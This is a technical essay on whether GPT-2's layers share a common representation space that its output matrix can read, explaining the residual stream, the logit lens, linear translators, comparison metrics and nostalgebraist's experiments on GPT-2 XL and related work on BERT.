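# Whether GPT-2's layers share one representation space that its output matrix can read

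## GPT-2's residual stream and four versions of the claim

GPT-2 is a language model that OpenAI described in 2019. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and a stack of layers changes that vector step by step. The model makes its prediction only from the vector that leaves the last layer. Training sets no target for the vectors in between, so it optimizes them only implicitly, while it optimizes the final vectors directly, as Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues note in *Jump to Conclusions* (2023).

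In 2020 the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *interpreting GPT*, applied GPT-2's last conversion step to vectors from the model's middle layers, and the words that came out often made sense. One possible explanation is that all of GPT-2's layers share one representation space, which the model's output matrix can read at any depth. This claim can mean at least four things. The weakest version states a fact about the wiring that holds for any model of this type, and the strongest predicts what happens when layers receive each other's inputs. Evidence for the weaker versions is easy to mistake for evidence for the stronger ones, and telling them apart takes some familiarity with how the model works.

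### One token's path through the model

GPT-2 comes in four sizes, which Radford, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, trained on about eight million web documents. (Their parameter counts run slightly lower than the ones below, because of an error that OpenAI later acknowledged.)

| Size | Layers | Width of the vector | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| small | 12 | 768 | 124 million |
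| medium | 24 | 1,024 | 355 million |
| large | 36 | 1,280 | 774 million |
| XL | 48 | 1,600 | 1,558 million |

All four use the same vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and can take in up to 1,024 tokens at once.

To process the last token of the text "The cat sat on the", GPT-2 first looks up the row for "the" in the embedding matrix, a table with one row of numbers per vocabulary item. It then adds a second learned vector for the token's position, here the fifth in the text. The sum is the starting state, $h_0$.

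Then come the layers, also called blocks. Each has two parts. The attention part takes in a normalized copy of the vector, along with normalized copies of the vectors at earlier positions, and computes an update from them. This is how information about "cat" and "sat" can reach the position of "the". GPT-2 adds the update to the vector. The MLP part, a small neural network with a hidden layer four times as wide as the vector, then takes a normalized copy of the new sum and computes another update, using this one position only. GPT-2 adds that as well. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, fold both parts into one term:

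$$h_{l+1} = h_l + F_l(h_l)$$

Here $h_l$ is the hidden state after $l$ layers and $F_l$ is everything the next layer adds. ($F_l$ also depends on the other positions through attention, but the notation omits them.) GPT-2 XL makes 96 additions, two per layer, to the same 1,600 numbers. Each block normalizes only the copy it computes with, so nothing rescales or replaces the running sum along the way. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel. The stream does no processing of its own, and every layer takes its input from it and adds its output to it.

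After the last layer $L$, the final LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain and adds a learned bias. The unembedding matrix $W_U$ then turns the result into 50,257 logits, one score per token. Each score is the dot product of the normalized state with one token's vector, so a token scores high when the state points its way. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides by their total, which makes them probabilities:

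$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

In GPT-2 the unembedding matrix is the transpose of the embedding matrix. OpenAI's code defines a single table and uses it at both ends of the network. In the small model this table holds about 38.6 million numbers, nearly a third of all its parameters. Because the table is shared, the vector that represents "mat" in the input is also the direction that raises the score of "mat" in the output. But the two ends use the table for different words. The state at our last position starts as "the" and has to end near "mat", or whatever else might follow. The shared table determines how to read the first and last states, but not how the model encodes anything in between.

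### The logit lens

Because every layer only adds, the last hidden state is any earlier one plus all the updates that come after it. Belrose and colleagues use this to write the model's output as a function of the state at an arbitrary layer:

$$\text{logits} = \mathrm{LN}_f\Big[\,h_l + \sum_{k=l}^{L-1} F_k(h_k)\Big]\,W_U$$

where $\mathrm{LN}_f$ is the final LayerNorm. The logit lens drops the sum:

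$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_l) = \mathrm{LN}_f[h_l]\,W_U$$

It requires no training and sets every later update to zero. Its output is exactly what GPT-2 would produce if we removed all the blocks after layer $l$ and left the rest unchanged.

The final LayerNorm divides by the spread of whatever vector it receives, so the lens responds to the direction of the hidden state and hardly at all to its length. Implementations differ slightly. The original plots by nostalgebraist used states after normalization but before the learned gains and biases, whereas the formula above includes them. The lens also replaces the later layers' contribution with zero, which is a choice. Belrose and colleagues point out that if this contribution, averaged across texts, is far from zero, then the last state always contains that constant and an earlier state lacks it. The output matrix would then receive a kind of vector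 it never gets in normal operation, and a strange reading could come from the missing constant rather than from the text.

### Four versions of the claim

From weak to strong, "the layers share one space" can mean:

1. Common sum: all hidden states have the same number of coordinates, and every layer adds to the same vector.
2. Translatability: for each layer there is one fixed linear map, the same for all texts, that brings its hidden states into the form the last layer uses.
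3. Direct readability: the output matrix can read every layer's hidden states with no map at all.
4. Interchangeability: later layers can work with a hidden state from another depth in place of their usual input.

The common sum is true by construction, so no experiment could count against it, and it holds equally for models on which the logit lens produces nonsense. It also implies very little about encoding, because two layers can add to the same 768 numbers and use different directions for the same fact, or the same direction for different facts. Elhage and colleagues expect layers to use this freedom, since layers can send separate messages through separate subspaces of the stream.

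Translatability can be tested empirically. Yom Din and colleagues, and independently Belrose and colleagues, fitted linear maps (called translators here) for every layer of GPT-2. A translator's poor performance on text outside its fitting data is ambiguous evidence against translatability, because it has two possible causes. The layer may hold the prediction in a form that no linear map can extract. Or the prediction may not be there yet, because attention has not yet brought in the words it depends on, and a map applied to one position at a time can't supply them. If a nonlinear map recovers the final prediction from the same hidden state where the best linear map fails, the first explanation is correct and translatability is false at that layer.

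A good score also needs careful interpretation, especially at early layers. The starting state $h_0$ contains only the current token and its position, but that is enough for some correct guesses because certain tokens tend to follow certain others. Elhage and colleagues show that a transformer with no layers predicts best by reproducing the frequencies of token pairs, such as "Barack" followed by "Obama". A translator at an early layer has to beat that baseline before its score is evidence of what the layers have computed.

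Nostalgebraist's plots suggest direct readability. Researchers also assume it when they apply the output matrix to middle layers; Yom Din and colleagues describe the practice as assuming "that representations at different layers operate in the same linear space". A thought experiment of nostalgebraist's shows how direct readability differs from translatability. Imagine a network that computes the same function as GPT-2 but rotates its vector by some arbitrary amount at each layer. A fixed map per layer (the reverse rotation) would recover all the information, but applying the output matrix directly would give nonsense. Evidence against direct readability is therefore a hidden state from which a translator gets the final prediction and the logit lens does not. The lens failing isn't enough by itself, because, again, the model may not have formed its prediction by that layer.

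This is also why it helps to separate whether layers share a space from whether they reach a prediction early. A layer could encode everything in a form the output matrix can read and still contain a poor prediction, which the lens would show clearly but later layers would overturn. Calling a hidden state logit-compatible, meaning that the lens gives a distribution close to the model's final one, implies both that the encoding matches and that the prediction is nearly finished.

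The interchangeability version of the claim is that a layer can use states from other depths, even though each of GPT-2's blocks has its own weights, fitted to the states it normally receives. If the encoding is the same at both depths, layer 20 should still do something useful when given the state that normally goes into layer 10. The final predictions should get somewhat worse, because ten layers were skipped, but they shouldn't collapse. A collapse would count against this version, most clearly if a linear map inserted before layer 20 repaired the damage, because that would mean the information was present but encoded differently.

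Full interchangeability includes direct readability, because the final LayerNorm and output matrix also read the stream, and the logit lens gives them a state from an earlier depth than they normally receive. Partial interchangeability does not guarantee direct readability. A model might tolerate the loss of any single layer because neighbouring layers use nearly the same encoding, while small changes add up over the whole depth until the output matrix can no longer read the early states. Experiments that skip one layer therefore test something rather different from experiments that skip thirty, though both bear on interchangeability.

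Interchangeability also requires a different kind of evidence from the two versions before it. A lens or a translator shows what an outside reader can extract from a hidden state, but not whether GPT-2 uses it. Belrose and colleagues cite earlier findings that probes (small models trained to read something off a network's internal states) can pick up features that have nothing to do with the network's performance. They reduce this risk by training their translators to match GPT-2's own output instead of the true next token, so that a translator gains nothing from information the model leaves unused at the end. But later layers might still ignore or erase the component that a lens picks up in the middle of the network. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and attention heads clear parts of the stream by writing the negative of what is already there. Finding out whether GPT-2 uses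 the component requires an intervention, i.e. changing the hidden state and checking whether the output changes with it.

nostalgebraist called the method a "lens" because it extracts one kind of information, scores over tokens, and hidden states presumably hold other kinds. Elhage and colleagues found that in the models they examined, token embeddings and unembeddings mostly involve a fairly small fraction of the stream's dimensions. Information that the layers store in the other dimensions barely shows up in the logits.

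### Measuring how close an early reading comes

Most of these tests compare two probability distributions at one position, the early one from a lens or translator and the final one from the complete model. An invented example with a five-word vocabulary shows how much the usual measures can differ on the same pair. The text is again "The cat sat on the".

| Next word | Final distribution | Early state A | Early state B |
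|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.96 |
| floor | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| sofa | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| roof | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| moon | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Top-1 agreement is the share of positions where the early and final distributions have the same most probable token. State B passes this test, but state A fails because its most probable token is "floor" and the model's is "mat".

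The rank of the final top token is where the model's eventual first choice ranks in the early distribution. For state A it is 2, since "mat" comes second. A rank of 2 is very good in a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, but a layer with that rank at every position would score zero on top-1 agreement.

Precision at k looks in the opposite direction. Yom Din and colleagues take the *early* top token and check whether it is among the k most probable tokens of the final distribution. "Floor" is second there, so state A scores 0 at k = 1 and 1 from k = 2 upwards. Precision at 1 is the same thing as top-1 agreement. (They also report surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the final distribution gives to the early top token.)

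KL divergence takes in the whole distribution. With $p$ for the final one and $q$ for the early one,

$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and it grows quickly when the early distribution gives almost no probability to tokens that are likely in the model's final distribution. With natural logarithms, it is about 0.07 for state A and about 1.05 for state B. State A is much closer by this measure, even though it fails on top-1 agreement, because B gives the correct top token far too much probability. KL divergence is not a distance, however. Swapping $p$ and $q$ changes the result, and values from successive layers don't add up like steps along a path. nostalgebraist first described the distributions as jumping away from the input and then converging smoothly on the output, but added a correction after readers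 objected that KL divergence is not a distance.

Perplexity scores the early distribution against the real text rather than the final distribution. It is the exponential of the average negative log probability given to the tokens that actually came next, and lower is better. A perplexity of 20 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among 20 equally likely options, while guessing uniformly over GPT-2's whole vocabulary would give 50,257. On WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, Radford and colleagues measured 29.41 for the small model and 18.34 for XL. Good perplexity doesn't require close agreement with the complete model. In the cat example, if the next word were "floor", state A would score better than the complete model at that position, because it gives "floor" a probability of 0.40 and the complete model gives it 0.25.

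Ranks in particular can make a lens look good even when its output doesn't depend on the text. Commas and very common words are often plausible continuations, so a lens that always puts them near the top will get decent ranks. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, a LessWrong post about a different lens, reports this problem. That lens's shared bias term had a correlation of 0.656 with the logarithm of token frequency. A useful check is to compare the lens's score with that of a single list of tokens, ordered by frequency and used at every position.

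## What the architecture and training imply

nostalgebraist imagined a network that computes the same function as GPT-2 but rotates its vector at every layer. Both networks have the same loss, so the training objective doesn't favor either one. To rule out the rotating network, a theoretical argument that GPT-2's layers share a space has to rely on how GPT-2 builds each state from the previous one, or on which networks the training procedure tends to produce among those with equal loss.

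An example with two words and two coordinates shows the difficulty. Suppose the output matrix represents "mat" by (1, 0) and "moon" by (0, 1). If we ignore LayerNorm for now, the state (1, 0) has a dot product of 1 with "mat" and 0 with "moon", so the logit lens gives "mat". If a layer then rotates every state by 90 degrees, (1, 0) becomes (0, 1) and the lens gives "moon", even though the rotation loses no information and a later layer can reverse it before the output.

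But a GPT-2 layer can only add to the state, so a quarter turn from (1, 0) to (0, 1) requires the update (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1). This update has length √2, about 1.41, which is longer than the state's length of 1. The layer would have to add a different update for each state, without improving any prediction.

In general, let $R_l$ be the rotation after layer $l$, so that the rotated network holds $h'_l = R_l h_l$. To stay in step with GPT-2, its layers must add

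$$G_l(h'_l) = (R_{l+1}R_l^{\top} - I)\,h'_l + R_{l+1}F_l(R_l^{\top}h'_l)$$

The first term is the extra update needed to rotate the representation from one layer's coordinates to the next layer's. It is zero only if neighbouring layers use the same rotation. The second term is GPT-2's own update in the new coordinates. It requires essentially no extra computation, because the layer's input and output weights can absorb the two rotations.

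### One rotation for the whole stream

Applying the same rotation at every layer changes nothing observable. Elhage and colleagues conclude that the residual stream has no privileged basis, since we could rotate every matrix that reads from it or writes to it and get the same model. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) prove this in *SliceGPT* for transformers with RMSNorm, a simpler normalization that rescales the vector without subtracting its mean. The logit lens is unaffected too, because the output matrix also rotates. Rotations could stop the output matrix from reading a layer directly only if they differ between layers.

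Ashkboos and colleagues needed exactly such rotations for their compression method, because "the signals at different blocks of the network were not aligned". To keep the model's output unchanged they had to insert an extra matrix into each skip connection, the path that carries the old state to the next sum. They couldn't merge this matrix into the existing weights, and GPT-2 has nothing like it. (The misalignment they saw concerns the directions in which the states vary most. Those can differ between blocks because the content differs, even if every direction keeps its meaning.)

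LayerNorm restricts even the common rotation. Take the state (3, 1). Subtracting its mean gives (1, −1), and rotating that by 90 degrees counterclockwise gives (1, 1). Rotating first gives (−1, 3), and subtracting the mean then gives (−2, 2). The order matters because, as *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains, subtracting the mean singles out the direction of the all-ones vector. Only rotations that keep this direction fixed or reverse it give the same result in either order.

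LayerNorm's mean subtraction only slightly restricts how the 768-dimensional stream can be rotated without changing the model's output, and rewriting the weights removes the restriction. Because subtracting the mean is a fixed linear operation, Ashkboos and colleagues move it into the weights that write to the stream. They also move LayerNorm's learned gains into the weights that read from the stream. This leaves RMSNorm, which permits any rotation. In GPT-2, the same rewriting would turn the shared embedding table into separate input and output tables, because each input embedding would have its mean subtracted and the output table would absorb the final LayerNorm's gains.

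GPT-2's blocks could do the job of the missing matrix themselves to some extent. The model's activation function, GELU, satisfies GELU(x) − GELU(−x) = x, so a pair of MLP neurons can pass one number through linearly. Rotating all 768 coordinates of the small model this way would take up to 1,536 neurons, half of the 3,072 in a layer. The rotation would also be exact only for states of one particular length, because the MLP receives a normalized copy of the state. Rotating a single plane takes only four neurons, so GPT-2 can re-encode a few things at each layer more easily than it can re-encode everything.

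In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) trained a transformer with a different fixed random rotation at every point where a layer reads from or writes to the stream. It performed essentially as well as the ordinary version, so the layers don't need common axes for their internal computations. But the rotations sat between the stream and the layers, and the stream itself still only summed what the layers wrote to it. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether training would ever produce nostalgebraist's network.

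### What the skip connection preserves

In *interpreting GPT*, the first explanation for the lens's success is that every layer computes x + f(x), which makes it very easy for a layer to leave things as they are. The precise version concerns directions that later layers leave alone. Let $u$ be a direction of length 1, and suppose no layer after $l$ writes anything along it. Then

$$u\cdot h_L = u\cdot h_l$$

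and this component's contribution to the logit of token $i$ is

$$\frac{(u\cdot h_l)(w_i\cdot u)}{s}$$

where $w_i$ is the token's vector in the output matrix, with the final gains folded in, and $s$ is the number by which the final LayerNorm divides. (For simplicity, $u$ is a direction that the mean subtraction leaves alone.) Only $s$ differs between the early reading and the final one, and it scales all such contributions equally. What the lens reads in this component is therefore what the component really adds to the final prediction, up to scale.

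The strength of this argument depends on how much of the state later layers leave unchanged. Suppose layer 10 stores information along some direction for layer 30 to use, and layer 31 erases it. If the output matrix associates that direction with "moon", the lens will show "moon" for twenty layers, even though the information has nothing to do with the moon. Because of the skip connection, a direction affects the output in the same way at every depth by default, but training can change this whenever doing so lowers the loss. nostalgebraist similarly writes that the basis stays the same "unless there's some reason to switch".

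### Weight decay and small steps

The second explanation in *interpreting GPT* is weight decay, a training rule that continually shrinks the weights towards zero. It could help the layers share one representation space by removing pointless rotations and by spreading necessary changes evenly over the layers, though the case for the first effect is much stronger.

Weight decay should gradually remove a pointless rotation, because the weights that produce it don't lower the loss. *Learning the identity* (Arditi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studies this in about the simplest network that has the problem, two linear layers with skip connections trained to copy their input from noisy examples. Setting all the weights to zero solves the task. So does any pair of layers in which the first changes the basis and the second changes it back, and all these solutions have the same expected loss.

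With one coordinate, the first layer multiplies its input by some number $a$ and the second by $1/a$. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a few examples at a time, settles at either $a = 1$ or $a = -1$, depending on the starting weights. Arditi and colleagues explain this with the noise in the gradients, whose expected squared size is

$$4\left(a^2 + \frac{1}{a^2}\right)$$

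on these solutions, and is smallest at those two points. At $a = -1$ the hidden state is the input with its sign reversed. A lens that ignored the second layer would get the opposite of the right answer, in a trained network with skip connections.

The result is similar in higher dimensions. When the noise was equal in all directions, the learned layers were close to orthogonal matrices, i.e. rotations or reflections, and weight decay also brought them close to the identity. When the noise was unequal, weight decay didn't fully restore the identity. Writing each weight matrix as a product of two matrices drove the weights to zero even without weight decay. That variant is more like GPT-2, whose attention and MLP parts both write to the stream through pairs of matrices. However, these were linear networks whose layers had nothing useful to compute. In GPT-2, a change of encoding that helps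 a later layer compute something can improve predictions enough to outweigh the weight decay penalty on the weights it requires.

The argument that weight decay favours spreading a change across layers is weaker, because it assumes that the size of an update is proportional to the size of a single weight matrix. Weight decay penalizes the squares of the weights. Under that assumption, the penalty is 1 if one layer makes a change of size 1, but only 48 × (1/48)², about 0.02, if 48 layers each make 1/48 of it. In GPT-2, however, the size of an update depends roughly on the product of two matrices. In a simple model with two factors $a$ and $b$ whose product is $u$, the smallest possible penalty $a^2 + b^2$ is $2u$, so the total penalty is 2 whether one layer makes the whole change or 48 layers each make 1/48 of it.

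It is also unclear how the premise applies to GPT-2. nostalgebraist says that transformers are "usually trained with weight decay" but doesn't give GPT-2's setting, and OpenAI released the model's weights without its training code.

Small updates can add up to a large rotation. Spread over the 48 layers of GPT-2 XL, the quarter turn from the example takes just under 2 degrees per layer, and each update is about 3% as long as the state. For linear residual networks, Hardt and Ma (2016) prove in *Identity Matters in Deep Learning* that any linear map with positive determinant, which includes every rotation, is a product of layers $I + A_i$ in which the size of every $A_i$ shrinks in proportion to one over the depth. Small updates therefore imply that neighbouring layers use similar encodings, but they are little evidence about whether layers as far apart as 5 and 45 do.

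### Does each layer lower the loss?

A different argument starts from the loss and tries to show that each layer improves a running prediction. Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, developed it for image classifiers, and Belrose and colleagues carried it over to transformers. Let $\mathcal{L}(h)$ be the loss we get by applying the final LayerNorm and output matrix to a state $h$ and comparing the result with the true next token. At a middle layer this is just the logit lens's loss. If the layer's update is small, then to first order

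$$\mathcal{L}(h_{l+1}) = \mathcal{L}(h_l + F_l(h_l)) \approx \mathcal{L}(h_l) + F_l(h_l)\cdot\nabla\mathcal{L}(h_l)$$

and applying this at every layer gives

$$\mathcal{L}(h_L) \approx \mathcal{L}(h_0) + \sum_{l=0}^{L-1} F_l(h_l)\cdot\nabla\mathcal{L}(h_l)$$

Training lowers the left-hand side, so it favours updates that have a negative dot product with the gradient, meaning they point partly against it. If every layer's update does this, the layers together resemble gradient descent on the hidden state, and the lens's prediction should improve from layer to layer.

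The approximation requires small updates, but Jastrzębski and colleagues found that the first few blocks in two of their four architectures changed the state by up to twice its length. The slope at the starting point poorly predicts the loss after a step that large.

Another problem, which doesn't depend on step size, is that training lowers the total, and the total doesn't determine the individual terms. Nostalgebraist's rotated network ends with the same loss as GPT-2, but its lens loss could rise for thirty layers and fall over the last eighteen. The derivation makes steady improvement plausible only if the output matrix can already decode the middle states, which is what we want to establish.

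So the measurements are better evidence than the derivation. In the image classifiers, the cosine between a block's update and the gradient was consistently negative, most strongly in the later blocks. Belrose and colleagues repeated the test on Pythia 6.9B, a language model with 32 layers, and found a negative cosine at least 95% of the time at every layer. The cosines never exceeded 0.05 in size, but they were still far larger than chance would produce, because comparing whole sequences at once gave the space over eight million dimensions. Even at a cosine of 0.05, only 0.25% of the update's squared length lies along the gradient. The remaining 99.75% has no first-order effect on this loss. Some of it may be preparation for later layers, and it could also include large changes of encoding.

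### The same table for the current word and the next

GPT-2 uses the same embedding table for input and output. Applying the output matrix to the starting state at the last position of "The cat sat on the" will therefore usually give the highest score to "the", because a vector tends to have a large dot product with itself. This reading is clear, but it describes the input word, whereas the final state has to produce a high score for the next word, "mat".

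Without any layers, the shared table would also predict the next token poorly. Token $j$ would score essentially $w_i\cdot w_j$ after token $i$, which is the same in both directions, so "Obama" after "Barack" would score about as high as "Barack" after "Obama". (The position vector and the final LayerNorm change this somewhat.) Elhage and colleagues don't expect unembedding to be the inverse of embedding in general, but GPT-2's shared table makes them something like inverses, so the layers have to convert current words into next words.

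Here the skip connection works against a readable prediction, because the component for "the" stays in the sum and keeps raising the score of "the" unless some layer removes it. Yet GPT-2 can't just discard the word, since attention at later positions may need information about it. *interpreting GPT* describes the resulting trade-off: the longer the state resembles the current token, the fewer layers remain for turning it into the next one. nostalgebraist expected a gradual shift from the current token to the next around the middle of the network, and was surprised when the plots showed that the input token was mostly no longer readable after one layer.

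GPT-2 could store the current token as its typical successors, so that "plasma" becomes "the kind of word that comes after plasma". This would keep information about the current token in a form that also helps predict the next one. nostalgebraist doubted this, partly because the layers don't share weights, so each would have to memorize separately which successors correspond to which token.

The conflict also makes it hard to tell whether a layer has changed the prediction or the encoding. Suppose "the" is at (1, 0) and "mat" is at (0, 1). A layer that has learned that "mat" follows "the" adds (−1, 1) to (1, 0), the same vector the quarter turn added. The two differ only in their effects on other states. The quarter turn also sends (0, 1) to (−1, 0), while a layer that has learned just this one word pair can leave (0, 1) unchanged.

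### Can information hide from the output matrix?

If GPT-2 has to keep the current token without predicting it, it has, strictly speaking, almost nowhere to store that token without affecting the output. The output matrix takes dot products with 50,257 token vectors in a space of at most 1,600 dimensions. In practice, so many learned vectors will span the whole space, so every direction changes some logits. There are minor exceptions, since the final LayerNorm removes the component along the all-ones vector and nearly all information about length, and softmax ignores anything that raises every logit equally. Apart from these, someone with all 50,257 logits could in principle solve for the normalized state.

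In practice the lens can miss a great deal, because a direction can change the logits without visibly changing the prediction. If a token's logit is 15 below the top token's, raising it by 3 increases its probability relative to the top token's from about 0.3 in a million to about 6 in a million. A later layer could use that difference, but the top-ranked words and the KL divergence would barely change. In the comments on *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist suggested that GPT-2 might use the directions of nearly impossible tokens for intermediate computation and subtract them at the end.

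Another commenter thought the model might store the input in parts of the space that matter little to the output. nostalgebraist was sceptical, because fitting 50,000 tokens into 1,600 dimensions should leave no dimension unused. Elhage and colleagues found that embeddings and unembeddings occupy a fairly small fraction of the dimensions, which supports the commenter, though they studied their own models rather than GPT-2. The remaining dimensions would be especially convenient for storage because the model would not need to clear them before the output.

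### Which versions follow

The architecture guarantees only that all layers add to a common sum. If the layers merely rotated the representation, a fixed linear map could still translate early states into late ones, however large the rotation. But GPT-2's layers aren't linear, and *Representing smooth functions as compositions of near-identity functions* (2018) extends Hardt and Ma's result to nonlinear maps by showing that a deep enough stack of small steps can produce any smooth, invertible map that stretches and shrinks distances by bounded amounts. Early and late states could therefore be related in a way that no single matrix captures, even if each layer changes the state very little.

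What the output matrix can read directly from GPT-2's hidden state depends on depth. At $h_0$, it reads the current token rather than a prediction of the next one. Near the end, it should read something close to the final prediction, provided that the few remaining updates are small. In between, it is reasonable to assume by default that the state is readable, because of the skip connection and because training apparently doesn't favor rotations that serve no purpose. But neither limits how much GPT-2 can re-encode the state when doing so is useful.

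The theory supports interchangeability only between neighbouring layers. If one layer changes the state only slightly, it and the next layer usually receive similar inputs, so swapping them should do limited damage. The theory makes no prediction for layers that are far apart.

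## Reading the middle layers with GPT-2's own output matrix

*interpreting GPT* measures what the output matrix reads between the first and last layers of GPT-2 XL, the 48-layer model, on a handful of texts.

### Twenty tokens from an abstract

The main text is the abstract of the paper on GPT-3, OpenAI's successor to GPT-2. nostalgebraist plotted two consecutive stretches of ten tokens from its middle, and GPT-2 also had the preceding text as context. The paper appeared in 2020, after GPT-2's training, so none of the early correct guesses can come from memorization.

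Each plot is a grid with a column for each token and a row for each layer shown. Layers are numbered from 0 to 47, and the plots skip alternate layers in between. To fill each cell, nostalgebraist took the layer's output after normalization but before the learned gains and biases, and multiplied it by the transpose of the embedding matrix. One version shows the top token in each cell, another shows the rank at that layer of the model's final top token, and a third shows the KL divergence between the final distribution and the layer's.

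In the grid of top tokens, the earliest layers often give nonsense. Later layers give words with the right part of speech or register, and then better guesses, although some tokens skip a stage. After "an aut", an early guess is "oreceptor", which would complete "autoreceptor", and later layers change it to the correct "oregressive". After "GPT-3, an", the early guesses include "enormous" and "massive", which both suit a description of GPT-3, though "massive" can't follow "an". After "175", an early "million" gives way to a comma. The abstract continues with "billion", so the readings moved away from a closer word as they approached GPT-2's final guess.

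The middle layers look closer to the final output when judged by token ranks than by top guesses. In these layers, the final top token usually ranks near the top, even where another token is still ahead of it.

A network that rotated its vector arbitrarily at every layer would produce nonsense until the last row, and "oreceptor" after "aut" is very unlikely to be a coincidence in a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. So the output matrix can read at least something in some of the middle layers. The plots don't show how often, because they cover twenty neighbouring tokens and a reader has to judge by eye what counts as sensible. (nostalgebraist's list of sensible early guesses includes "000" after "GPT-3".)

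### The jump after the first block

In the KL grid, the divergence from the final distribution drops sharply after the first block and then shrinks smoothly. nostalgebraist first took this to mean that GPT-2 immediately discards the input and works on predictions from then on.

An example with invented numbers shows why the drop is weak evidence for that. At the last position of "The cat sat on the", the starting state gives nearly all the probability to "the". Suppose each of the five plausible next words gets only $e^{-40}$. The KL divergence between the final distribution and this reading is about 38.7. Suppose the first block then scrambles the state so that the lens gives all 50,257 tokens the same probability. The divergence falls to about 9.6, even though the reading now contains no information about the next word. A steep drop therefore shows that the reading no longer puts nearly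 all its probability on the current token, but the state may be no closer to a prediction.

Two readers suggested measuring the divergence from the input instead, and nostalgebraist added the results in an addendum. Since the input reading puts almost everything on the current token $c$, this divergence is roughly

$$D_{KL}(\text{input}\,\|\,\text{layer}) \approx -\log q_l(c)$$

where $q_l(c)$ is the probability that the reading at layer $l$ gives to that token. There is still a jump after the first block, but it is far smaller. The darkest colour, for a divergence of 30, never appears, whereas the starting state's divergence from the output had been well above 30. The formula itself accounts for part of this contrast. With natural logarithms, a reading that spreads its probability evenly scores only 10.8, and a score of 30 requires a probability of about one in ten trillion.

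The ranks in the addendum are the main reason to doubt that the input vanishes. The current token loses first place immediately, but after the first block its rank is often in the hundreds or thousands, while a token at a random place in the list would average about 25,000. The output matrix can still reveal a trace of the current token many layers later.

Token frequency can't fully explain these ranks, because the ranks of three commas in the same passage changed very differently across the layers. In another text, the rare word "plasma" kept a very good rank. nostalgebraist guessed that early layers preserve rare tokens so that later positions can copy them, but "G" and "PT" were not especially well preserved where they first appeared in the abstract.

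One commenter found the jump unsurprising. The embedding can support only a prediction based on a single word, and the first block is the first to use the preceding words, so the biggest improvement should come there. This explains why the prediction would improve, but not why the current token stops being the top prediction, since GPT-2 could add context and still rank "the" first. The first block also contains the first MLP, which can turn a word into its usual successors without any context. Running the block without attention would help separate the two explanations, because if "the" still lost first place, the change would not require context.

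Nobody seems to have located a single layer where GPT-2's states shift from the current token to the next. Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift*, looked for this shift in other models. In Gemma-2-2B, they used 1,000 sequences from WikiText to check at each layer whether the current or the next token was among the lens's top five. In their printed example, the first seven layers mostly give the current token, the middle layers mostly give nothing recognizable, and the last layers give the next token or something similar. Based on measures of similarity, the shift happens at about layer 17 of 26. It happens at other depths in Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B.

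The only GPT-2-style models in the paper are small ones that Lys and colleagues trained to test the effect of weakening the skip connection. Weakening it only at the first layer lowered the validation loss. That fits the idea that a GPT-2-like model benefits from reducing the current token's influence early, but it doesn't show where the turn happens in GPT-2 itself.

### Copying "plasma" and repeated text

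nostalgebraist also tested a text in which the phrase "when people say plasma" occurs twice. At the second "say", GPT-2 XL correctly predicts "plasma", but the word comes out on top only in the very last layers and ranks poorly before that. This surprised nostalgebraist, because a simple rule of continuing any repetition would have been enough.

In another example, the same text repeats exactly, over and over. Even after several repetitions, only the upper half of the network predicts the continuation.

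The state at the second "say" can't contain the earlier "plasma" until attention brings the word over, which may happen late. The addendum fits this explanation, because the lens does show "plasma" at the position where the word first occurs. But attention might also bring the word over early, in a scrambled form that the output matrix can't read until later layers unscramble it. Both examples are evidence against the idea that GPT-2 always has a nearly finished prediction by the middle of the network. They aren't evidence against direct readability, because the logit lens alone can't distinguish late arrival from scrambling.

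### A precursor on BERT

Another comment on the post pointed to a paper from a few months earlier that used essentially the same technique on BERT, a Google model that learns by filling in masked words from the text on both sides. In *BERT's output layer recognizes all hidden layers?*, Kao, Wu and colleagues (2020) fed BERT unmasked sentences, applied its output layer to the states of every layer, and counted how often the output matched the input token.

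For most of the models tested, accuracy at the intermediate layers was above 80%. Layers 8 and 9 returned the example sentence "it's a bittersweet and lyrical mix of elements" intact. Layer 12 didn't, even though the output layer received only layer 12's states during training.

This result differs from nostalgebraist's, although the method is similar. For an unmasked word, the current token is the natural reading at both BERT's input and its output, so the skip connection helps the reading, but it hinders the reading in GPT-2, which has to predict the next token. Masked positions are a closer comparison, because there BERT has to predict a word it hasn't received. Yom Din and colleagues found that, at these positions, direct readings from the first ten layers of a 24-layer BERT almost never matched its final prediction.

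Kao and colleagues also found that BERT-large was an exception to the 80% figure, with much lower accuracy than BERT-base, especially in the early layers. Both models have skip connections and LayerNorm, so these features don't guarantee that middle layers are easy to read, though they may help.

### Larger samples

The largest gap in nostalgebraist's evidence is the lack of averages. Yom Din and colleagues supplied them in 2023 for all four sizes of GPT-2. They picked one random position in each of 3,000 Wikipedia validation sentences and compared the direct reading at every layer with the model's final top token. They did the same for readings made through a linear map fitted on other sentences.

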